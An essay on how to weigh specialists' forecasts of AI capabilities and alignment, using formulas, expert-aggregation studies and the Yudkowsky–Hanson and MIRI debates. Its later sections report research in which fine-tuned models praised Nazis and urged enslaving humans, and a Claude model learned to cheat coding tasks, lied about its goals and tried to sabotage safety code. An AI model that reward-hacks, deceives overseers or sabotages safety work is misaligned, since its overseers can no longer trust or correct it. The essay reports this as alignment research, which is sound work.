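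Anyone who extrapolates from past progress can be misled. A generalist has no method of her own, so she will probably extrapolate from progress on the problem as a whole. Her prediction will then account for a rival method that is already winning, but not for one that has yet to compete. Generalists can also overlook computing power and data. They probably do so more often than AI researchers, who have to keep track of both for their work, and about as often as biologists or number theorists who do not follow AI.

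The mistake of judging a problem's difficulty by one method starts with specialists, but generalists can pick it up from them. In 1997, someone who asked Go programmers why Go was hard for computers would have heard why chess methods failed. Asking image recognition researchers too could have guarded against the mistake, but few people would have thought to do that before anyone had treated a Go board as an image.

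Mainly specialists prefer explanation to performance, because a generalist whose record depends on accurate forecasts has little reason to care how a program works. The penalty for novelty is more widespread. In the grant experiment, evaluators far from a proposal's subject gave the most novel ideas lower scores, just as those close to it did. All of them were accomplished medical researchers, though, so the result may not hold for people outside science. Career and status concerns affect only people with a position in the field or a product to sell, and sellers tend to be too optimistic, like the executives who promised driverless cars by 2020.

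Where specialists and generalists forecast the same AI benchmarks, the difference between their forecasts was small compared with the error they shared. When Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH scores in 2021, for example, both the forecasters and the AI experts he consulted predicted scores that were far too low. Explanations that apply only to specialists, such as professional pride, can therefore account for only a small part of the error on those benchmarks. Pride may have mattered more for Go in 2014 or proteins in 2018, where nobody collected and scored generalists' forecasts for comparison.

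## How much weight should a specialist's forecast of AI capabilities get?

A specialist usually knows how fast her own methods are improving but knows much less about what people in other fields are building. Anyone using her forecast of AI capabilities can allow for this by splitting it into two parts, one for the methods she knows and one for every other route to the same result.

### Two routes to one result

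Call *a* the yearly rate at which the methods she knows would solve the problem, and *b* the yearly rate for everything else. If both rates stay constant and the two routes are independent, the chance of a solution within *t* years is

1 − exp(−(a + b)t)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718… raised to the power x. Suppose that she gives her own methods a 10 per cent chance in ten years. Then exp(−10a) is 0.9, which makes *a* about 0.0105, or roughly 1 per cent a year. If *b* is 0.03, the chance of a solution by any route is 1 − exp(−0.405), or 33 per cent. If *b* is 0.005, it is only 14 per cent.

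The correction matters most when the specialist is pessimistic about her own methods. If she had given them a 60 per cent chance, a *b* of 0.03 would raise the total only to 70 per cent.

In the formula, her figure should cover only her own methods. Many forecasts already include some allowance for other methods, and adding *b* to those forecasts counts the same possibility twice. For example, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within ten years at about 15 per cent. That figure included an allowance for a proof by AI, though the allowance was much too small.

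The rate *b* is hard to estimate because nobody is a specialist in everything else. The method that eventually works may not exist yet, and if it does, its developers may never have heard of the specialist's problem. *b* also rises for thousands of problems at once when a general-purpose language model improves, so a figure based on the twentieth century is probably too low for mathematics today. And if the specialist uses the same language model as everyone else, the two routes are no longer independent.

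A list of famous surprises errs in the other direction, making *b* too large because it omits the problems that no outside method solved. Suppose someone estimates *b* from five problems that specialists had each worked on for twenty years before an outside method solved them. That is five successes in 100 years of work, so *b* is 0.05, which raises the specialist's forecast from 10 to 45 per cent. If specialists also spent twenty years on each of 45 other problems that no outside method solved, the full count is five successes in 1,000 years. Then *b* is 0.005, a tenth of the first estimate, and her forecast rises only to 14 per cent.

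Estimating *b* properly takes a list of attempts that includes the failures. OpenAI came close to providing one in its October 2026 release. It had given its model about 4,000 mathematics problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. The 9 per cent figure isn't a yearly rate, it includes some partial results, and OpenAI chose the problems, but it is a better starting point than a list of breakthroughs.

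### Twenty specialists from one field

Asking more specialists seems an obvious way to get a better forecast, but it helps less than one might expect. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of the forecasts is as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this effective number. With *r* at 0.5, twenty experts count as 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. A thousand would count as just under two, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

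If each forecast has error variance σ², the average of *n* forecasts has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of *m* independent forecasts has error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

Economists' forecasts show how large *r* can be. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) examines a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States that began in 1968 and has recently had about 40 participants. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.80 for economic growth and 0.58 for inflation. By the formula, all 40 economists are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation. Averaging five forecasts of growth cut the mean squared error by 16 per cent compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen cut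 it by only 18 or 19. The paper also proves that when the correlations differ, using their average as *r* gives the right result for a typical group.

Experts make the same errors largely because they use the same evidence. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence plus noise, and find that the correlation between the pieces of evidence has the most effect on how closely experts agree. Suppose two experts rely on the same two pieces of evidence, which have a correlation of 0.5. One gives the first piece twice the weight of the second, and the other does the reverse. Apart from noise, their opinions will have a correlation of 0.93. Two specialists who disagree strongly about which results in their field matter may therefore give almost the same forecast for AI.

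Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations between experts, from 0.60 for magazine staff predicting advertising sales to as high as 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because good forecasters agree partly because they are right, and only shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion.

A few people from different fields can be more informative than a large panel from one. If three forecasters are as accurate as the twenty specialists but their errors have a correlation of only 0.2, they count as 3 ÷ 1.4, or 2.1, independent forecasters. Such people are hard to find for AI forecasts. In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI's progress, despite their very different backgrounds. The twenty specialists are still useful for learning what their field believes, but their agreement should not make anyone ten times as confident.

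### Weights from a track record

A forecaster who has done well deserves more weight. Under Bayes' rule, each forecaster's new weight is her current weight times the probability she gave to what actually happened, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 100 per cent. In 2022 the tournament's domain experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. If the two groups started with equal weights, the experts now get 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3), or 79 per cent, and the superforecasters get 21 per cent.

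If the experts put the chance of a new achievement at 30 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 10, weighting the experts at 0.79 and the superforecasters at 0.21 gives a combined forecast of about 26 per cent. Equal weights would give 20 per cent.

One result is far too little evidence to justify that shift. If AI had narrowly missed gold, which could easily have happened with a harder set of problems, the weights would have moved only to 52 for the superforecasters and 48 for the experts, because the superforecasters had put the chance of a miss at 97.7 per cent and the experts at 91.4. A single surprising success moves the weights much more than a single unsurprising failure does.

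The tournament's other AI questions add less evidence than they seem to. The experts also gave more probability to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks, and multiplying all four ratios would give the experts 98 per cent of the weight. But all four questions depended on how fast large language models would improve, so they are closer to one test than to four. Over all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, the two groups were about equally accurate.

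The laboratory trial of novices favours the superforecasters. For the group with language models, they had forecast a success rate of 16 per cent and the virologists 40 per cent, and the actual rate was 5.2 per cent. Updating the weights requires an assumption about how likely each group thought such a low result was. If each forecast is treated as a bell curve around the median with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the result was 3.9 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast, and the virologists' weight falls from 79 to 49 per cent. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it falls to 25 per cent.

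These figures shouldn't really be combined into one running total, because the AI experts of 2022 predicted a test score, while the virologists of 2025 predicted what beginners could do in a laboratory. Each weight should apply to one kind of forecaster on one kind of question. That leaves very few results for each weight, and estimating skill from a few results adds error. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* offers this as one explanation of why simple methods, such as treating all experts as equally skilled, perform so well when the record is short.

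### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to build an expert's track record in an afternoon instead of a decade. Since the late 1980s, analysts have used his method on subjects such as nuclear safety, food poisoning and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

The analysts mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a test question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016.

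Each expert gets two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible her results would be if her probabilities were right. Suppose she gives 90 per cent ranges for ten test questions. If those ranges were well calibrated, the chance of three or more true values falling outside them would be about 7 per cent, so an expert with three misses may just have been unlucky. The chance of seven or more misses would be about one in 110,000. This score also depends on whether roughly half of the true values lie above her medians. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because a range that covers every possible answer is always right but useless. Her weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a threshold get no weight.

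The analysts then average the experts' probabilities, not their ranges. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure AI will reach a milestone between 2027 and 2029, and another is equally sure it will do so between 2050 and 2060. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2038.5 to 2044.5, a period both think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities. In the *Salmonella* study, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533 positive samples, while the median of their combined probabilities was close to the true figure of 200.

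In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5 per cent level. In each study, the researchers calculated weights based on each expert's performance on about 80 per cent of the test questions, then scored the weights on the rest. These weights beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by luck less than once in five million tries.

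They also checked whether the differences between experts were real. In each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel members 1,000 times. If the differences were only a matter of chance, the original panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled panels' in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Weighting experts by performance helped less than these results suggest. Averaging the experts' medians produced a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as giving equal weight to each expert's full probability distribution. Performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12 per cent compared with equal weights. Anyone without the time to write test questions can get most of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions equally.

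In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the weights hold up on new questions and whether they encourage experts to report honestly on every question. To test the first concern, he removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers used the same approach and found a clear advantage across a set of 28 studies but none across a larger set of 40.

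Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weights, which produce the correct combined forecast of 50 per cent. Removing one tail makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combined forecast for tails falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. The test then scores that forecast on the removed tail. The same happens with every toss, so good weights score badly.

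The example is convincing, but performance weighting has other problems. On new questions, performance-weighted forecasts had slightly worse statistical accuracy than equally weighted ones, and scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower. The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, seven experts received no weight with some sets and all the weight with others. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and people who have worked with him.

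The main difficulty in testing AI forecasters is writing questions that resemble the real one. A virologist who accurately estimates infection rates has shown that she knows virology and the limits of her knowledge, but not that she can predict what a language model will do in virology. A better test would ask her to predict the scores of next spring's best models on several biology benchmarks. Even her accuracy on that test may be weak evidence about her forecasts for 2040, since in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to people's long-range views.

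### When to defer to specialists

Deferring to specialists makes most sense on questions where they have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this view from opposite sides. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

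Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, though at first they can't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any reliable public clue would already have changed the price. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasters fail it too.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein also argue that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, are better at judging unpaid bills than at spotting fraud. Professionals can feel equally sure about both kinds of task, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

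Specialists meet the two conditions on many questions about AI. A chemist who has compared thousands of X-ray patterns with the compounds that produced them can tell whether a robot has made a new material. A radiologist knows which parts of her work a scan-reading program would not do. A protein scientist sees every two years how far his colleagues' methods have come, and AlQuraishi's forecast of their progress was good. An outsider who overrules the specialists will usually be wrong about whether a claimed result is genuine, what a benchmark leaves out, and how fast the field's own methods will improve.

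Predicting when any method will first solve a famous problem is a different kind of task. Each problem is first solved only once, so a specialist may get feedback on such a prediction once in her career, too late to use it. Twenty years of work on Go programs gave nobody practice at predicting when one would beat the best human players. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, a specialist's strong feeling that something is decades away should count for little unless she can give reasons that others can check.

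Few other people meet those conditions either. Superforecasters get feedback by practising on questions that are mostly settled within a year or so, but that feedback doesn't cover events twenty years away.

### The case for trends and generalists

When clues are weak, a simple formula often does better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Formulas do better mainly because they are consistent, while a person may judge the same case differently on a second look. In one study, 29 clinicians used test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula that imitated each clinician's way of judging was almost always more accurate than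 the clinician.

The equivalent formula for AI is to extend the trend in a benchmark score. No score can go above 100 per cent, so a straight line soon fails, and it is better to extend the odds, which are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Suppose the best model's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent in a year. Its odds rose fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. If they rise fourfold each year, they will reach 4 after one more year, which is a score of 80 per cent, and 16 after two, which is 94 per cent. A straight line would also give 80 per cent after one year, but an impossible 110 per cent after two.

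This took no knowledge of the subject, and similar reasoning correctly predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath while mathematicians were still explaining why the benchmark was so hard. But Kahneman and Klein warn that a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Benchmarks meet the first two requirements but not the third, because a new method can break the trend, as one did in the ImageNet contest in 2012.

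Generalists are practiced at turning vague impressions into probabilities, and they can compare a trend with several specialists' objections to it. But in 2022 the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, so a generalist who doesn't follow the latest results can't replace someone who does.

The weights should therefore depend on the question. For a benchmark score a year or two away, the trend should get most of the weight, and specialists should mainly explain why it might change. On whether a method works outside the benchmark, specialists in the setting where people will use it should get most of the weight. For a first success ten or more years away, nobody's judgement deserves much confidence. A specialist's estimate for her own methods is a good value for *a*, and a forecast should use several values of *b* and give a range. In the 10 per cent example, the range is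 14 to 33 per cent.

### Questions to ask of a forecast

A reader who has only the forecast, or a few minutes with the person who made it, can ask these questions:

1. Does it cover every method, or only the ones the forecaster uses? If she says "every method", ask which others she considered. If she can't name any, treat her figure as *a*.

2. What exactly would count as success? "AI will do research" could mean proving a stated theorem or choosing a problem worth working on, and these may be years apart.

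3. What is the probability by two different dates? At a constant rate, 10 per cent in ten years means about 3 per cent in the first three. A forecaster who says 8 per cent for the first three years expects something soon and should be able to say what.

4. When did she last try the best available system on her own problems? The biologists' forecasts for the virology test were out of date within months.

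5. What does the trend predict, and why should it stop? "The remaining problems need long proofs, and the models lose track after ten pages" is a reason that others can test every few months. "Machines don't understand" is not.

6. Do the other experts who agree with her work in the same field? If so, their agreement adds little, and one call to someone who builds AI systems may be worth more than ten further calls to her colleagues.

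7. How have her earlier forecasts on this kind of question turned out? Five scored answers are better than a prize, though still not many.

8. What result in the next year would change her mind? Jitendra Malik set such a condition for neural networks and switched when they met it. A specialist who can name such a result has given the reader something to watch for, even if her date is wrong.

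## How much weight should specialists' forecasts about alignment get?

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A system can be very capable and badly aligned, like a skilled accountant who steals. Forecasts about alignment range from "this training data will make the model flatter its users" to "a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone".

Four groups of narrow specialists make forecasts about alignment. Theorists of idealised agents, who have thought longest about systems that do not exist yet, use mathematics and thought experiments to work out how a very capable AI would behave if it pursued a fixed goal. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside neural networks to find out how the networks produce their answers. Engineers at AI companies, who know most about existing systems, train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Machine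 learning researchers, most of whom work on making systems more capable, answer surveys about the risk of catastrophe.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the theorists' best-known organization. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson, the economist who later surveyed AI veterans, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Both also revealed which methods they expected to work.

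In a November post on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for 30 years, but he thought this proved nothing by itself. He was harsher about programs that manipulate statements in formal logic, which he did not expect to become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. He thought a neural network was easier to analyse than such a program, because more of the thinking happens inside the computer, where someone can look at it.

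On 7 December he described being asked whether he was using neural networks in his own work and replying, "I think emphatically not." He argued that people who do not know how their AI works cannot predict that it will do anything good. His list of proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence included buying a supercomputer as fast as the human brain and running the best neural network algorithms on it.

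AI companies later did something close to that. When the discussion site LessWrong reran the post as *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a reader objected that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand, but work". Yudkowsky gave no date and did not rule out neural networks, so his remark is not a clear route error, but anyone who used it to guess where AI would come from would have looked in the wrong place. His defenders reply that his objection was about safety, and that he was wrong only about how soon the networks would succeed.

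His point about understanding has held up much better. The blog The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as guessing that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how neural networks work. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI still maintain that intelligence can be understood in principle, but they admit that nobody is close to understanding it.

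Hanson backed a different losing method, Cyc, a project whose staff wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language. In a post defending it on Overcoming Bias on 1 December, he expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could read ordinary writing. A commenter asked whether an AI might skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what language models did. Five days later Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He did better on the more general point that an AI would have to inherit a large part of what people already know, as language models did from text.

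The two men disagreed about a lot, but a reader who took a position midway between theirs would still have missed the method that worked.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about testing in *Friendly Projects vs. Products* (2008). Yudkowsky wrote that a safe AI would have to modify itself a billion times in a row without changing its ultimate goals, which required mathematics that nobody had. He rejected testing as a solution because an AI would face different conditions in a test than it would once it was powerful. Hanson asked why it would be useless to test AIs as they approached human level and slow down when necessary. Specialists still disagree about this, and nothing that has happened since could have settled it.

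### Did theorists expect AI to misunderstand people?

MIRI's 2017 research agenda treated an AI mainly as an agent whose goal somebody has to get right. It gave the example of a machine that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. MIRI judged that nobody could code everything the machine's operators intend, so the machine would have to learn their intentions from data, as image recognisers learn what a cat looks like.

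Language models then learned a good deal about human intentions from ordinary text. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI should therefore admit that alignment looked easier than MIRI had expected. Many readers thought he was accusing MIRI of having predicted that AI would never understand human values, though he said at the top of the post that he was not.

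Barnett distinguishes between understanding values, specifying them and caring about them. An AI might understand what people value but lie about it or keep silent. Specifying values means having a system that can tell people how good any outcome is, about as well as an ordinary person could. Caring means the AI acts on those values. Barnett claims that MIRI expected both specifying and caring to be hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the specification problem, since it answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant.

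He has good evidence that MIRI worried about specification. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In an older parable by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it.

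Soares replied that he recalled people expecting an AI to learn what humans value by reading Wikipedia, and thinking the hard part would be making it care. The 2017 agenda supports his recollection. It warned that being clever enough to figure out its intended goals would not be enough to make a system pursue them. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

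MIRI said early on that making an AI care about human values was a separate problem from specifying them, but it also presented specification as a serious difficulty, and language models have made that part look much easier. Its members were also wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities. In 2010 Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to someone who thought controlling the Earth's destiny "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger of MIRI later conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans at general science. The order matters because people can use an AI that understands them to help with alignment if it arrives before dangerous AIs do.

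How reassuring GPT-4 is depends partly on how reliable the specification has to be. Suppose a judge of plans, human or machine, wrongly approves one in every thousand bad plans. If an assistant proposes five bad plans, the chance that the judge approves any of them is about 0.5 per cent. If a far more powerful system searches through a million bad plans, the judge will approve about a thousand, and the system may prefer one of those because it scores well. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, while his critics think a strong enough search will find the faults in any judge that is only as good as a person.

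He also grants that GPT-4's good answers do not show that it cares about anything. A year later he regretted his careless wording, and a reviewer complained that the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress". Much of the discussion concerned what people had meant a decade earlier. If MIRI had written in 2010 that no machine would answer everyday moral questions as well as an average adult before 2030, nobody would have needed to argue about what it had predicted.

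### The result that few researchers foresaw

In early 2025 Owain Evans, Jan Betley and their colleagues reported a finding they had made by accident. For an earlier project, they had given OpenAI's GPT-4o a small amount of extra training on examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they asked the model how well it was aligned with human values, it rated itself much lower than before, so they tested it on questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, also produced some misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

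Before publishing, the team asked researchers who did not know the results to rate how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible findings that included the real ones. According to the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the survey as pre-registered, meaning the team had fixed its plan in advance.

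The survey cannot show which kind of specialist did best, because it was only "a little survey", as Evans calls it in 80,000 Hours' 2026 interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. But he knows of no theory that predicted the result. The survey is useful mainly because it recorded opinions before the outcome was known. Once the paper was out, a number of people on social media said they had expected the result all along, and *On Emergent Misalignment* expresses doubt that most of them had.

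Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic theorists, wrote of a chatbot that praised Hitler, "I wouldn't have called this outcome." He thought the result might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked, so that training it to write secure code also helps keep it decent elsewhere. He expected this to make early AIs safer for a while without changing how things end.

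Later experiments make it less clear what a good forecaster should have said. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 downloadable models, mostly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to details of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length accounted for much of the cure. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, however, calls the effect robust and reports new training sets that produce it more reliably. A specialist who had predicted that little would happen would have been right about many small models and wrong about GPT-4o. Evans suspects that weaker models do not understand why hiding a security hole is bad.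 If so, experience with small models is a poor guide to how larger ones will react.

### What the theorists described in advance

Anthropic repeated the experiment in conditions closer to its normal training. As Evans describes it, the company gave a Claude model coding tasks, some of which it could cheat on to get a high score. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to the tasks. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible and that humans would not like this, then answered that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers let it work on their actual safety code, it tried to sabotage the work.

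The 2017 agenda had described both parts of this in general terms, warning that a system may find clever, unintended ways to reach the goal it is given, and that it may understand what people want without wanting it too. A model that works out what its questioners would like to hear, and says it to deceive them, is a clear example of the second. Such a model would also give good answers to moral questions, which limits what Barnett's argument can show.

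Anthropic has also produced a milder case unintentionally. For internal tests of dangerous abilities, it trained some models to help with any request, including harmful ones. Evans reports that these models had some malicious tendencies of their own.

The theorists deserve partial credit for all this. They gave no date or frequency, and they mostly imagined a machine that pursues one goal with great precision. Evans instead describes a mixture of personalities in which the old helpful one still appears much of the time. He also finds current models not very strategic, since they often write out their plans to deceive where anyone can read them. Some people with views similar to MIRI's say that emergent misalignment fits their general expectation that training will generalise in ways nobody can predict, but almost any other unpleasant surprise would also fit it.

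| Date | Speaker | Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky | He would not use neural networks; people cannot trust an AI they do not understand | Networks succeeded; people still understand them poorly |
| December 2008 | Hanson | AIs will be able to use Cyc well before they can read ordinary writing | Route error |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky, agreeing with a commenter | Controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence | Wrong: models handle English and do not control the Earth |
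| 2017 | MIRI | An AI may understand people's goals without pursuing them | Seen in an Anthropic experiment; no date or rate given |
| 2017 | Soares | The broom that floods the room is a realistic picture of AI | Poor for how chatbots follow instructions; closer for models that cheat for a score |
| Before publication in 2025 | Researchers surveyed by Evans and colleagues | Broad misbehaviour after training on insecure code would be very surprising | It happened in GPT-4o, but less consistently in smaller models |

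### Why these forecasts are hard to score

Human extinction, the outcome that people most want to forecast, can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Years without it also provide very little evidence about which forecasters to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. If those risks are spread evenly over the 78 years, the expert's forecast implies a 99.2 per cent chance of surviving the first ten years, and the superforecaster's implies 99.9 per cent. Someone who began by trusting the two equally would, after ten years without extinction, favour the superforecaster by only 50.2 to 49.8.

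Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions has not been a useful guide to how much weight their long-range forecasts deserve, because in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament it was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. The institute will be able to check again when the next group of questions comes due in 2030. One, which concerns AI capability rather than alignment, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and domain experts at 9 per cent.

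Good behaviour is also ambiguous evidence. If a company finds a fault in a model, trains it away, and finds nothing when it tests again, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the fault from that test. An optimist and a pessimist can each feel confirmed by the same clean test, whereas in an ordinary forecasting question both sides accept the answer once it arrives. A warning may also look mistaken because engineers took it seriously and prevented what it predicted.

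Some alignment forecasts can be scored quickly, however. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular data will significantly increase a fault such as flattery or deception. The answers come from training the models. So far the forecasters have been AI models rather than human specialists. Leading models rated a case in which the fault increased as riskier than one in which it did not between 48 and 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A simple statistical formula, fitted to results from weaker models, scored 80 per cent on stronger models and new data. It relied mostly on how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour of any kind.

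The formula's Brier score was 0.134. The fault increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster who answered "22 per cent" every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, which is only somewhat worse. Chen and colleagues also measured faults with multiple-choice questions after small amounts of extra training. When they used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, models did better on the multiple-choice test in most cases, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. Predicting how a superhuman system will behave is much harder, but a specialist who had done well on a few hundred such questions would at least have a record of accurate forecasts.

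### Outside methods can help or hurt

An outside method can produce a capability sooner than specialists expect, and in alignment it can also make their safety work obsolete. MIRI spent years on agents with explicitly stated goals, and then the most capable systems turned out to be networks trained on text. The same could happen to work on today's language models. Evans sees some hope of catching a deceptive model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because current models are bad at controlling which parts of their reasoning they write down. But he says this depends on future models resembling current ones, and that models are quickly getting better at reasoning without writing anything. Qureshi, who interviewed him, reports promising but mixed results from newer tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Nobody knows how well either approach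 would work on a different kind of system.

Suppose an engineer correctly gives her safety method a 90 per cent chance of working on the AI of 2036 if that AI is built like today's. If there is an even chance that it will be built differently, and the method has only a 30 per cent chance of working on the different design, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 per cent. She may know a great deal about how likely the method is to work on AI built like today's, but no more than anyone else about whether the design will change.

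Help with alignment can also come from outside the field. The engineers who trained networks to predict the next word were not trying to solve the theorists' problem of specifying human values, but by Barnett's account they made a lot of progress on it. Ngo argues in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that evidence from economics, sociology and politics could improve technical work on alignment, because he thinks the same principles govern agents at every scale. Like a Go programmer in 1997, a theorist who says that alignment is hopeless with current ideas may therefore be wrong about the problem even if she is right about her own ideas.

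The two effects do not simply cancel out, because a capability arrives as soon as one method succeeds anywhere, while safety may require every powerful system to behave well, whichever method produced it. If three companies each build such a system by a different method, and each system has an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. An outside breakthrough in alignment therefore has to reach all three companies in time.

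In a November 2008 post, Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers took 17 years, from 1957 to 1974, to get from the first trainable networks to backpropagation, an idea that seems simple in retrospect. He argued that safety theory could take as long or longer, so it would be foolish to postpone it on the grounds that AI was 30 years away. He was wrong about neural networks, but that doesn't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on knowing which method will succeed.

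### Which specialist for which question

Engineers and evaluators deserve the most weight on how current models behave, because they can run the tests. Even they should test rather than guess how a model will change after a particular kind of training, since researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment and the best AI models forecast such changes little better than chance. Interpretability researchers are the best judges of what their tools can detect. When the leading ones say they do not understand how neural networks work, people who plan to rely on those tools should believe them.

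Alignment theorists have been more useful for describing what could go wrong than for predicting when, how often or in what kind of machine. Their descriptions of deception and clever shortcuts gave evaluators good things to look for, which someone who ignored the theorists because Yudkowsky disliked neural networks would have missed. Their probabilities of catastrophe call for more caution, as do those of machine learning researchers, most of whom have no record of forecasting how AI systems will behave.

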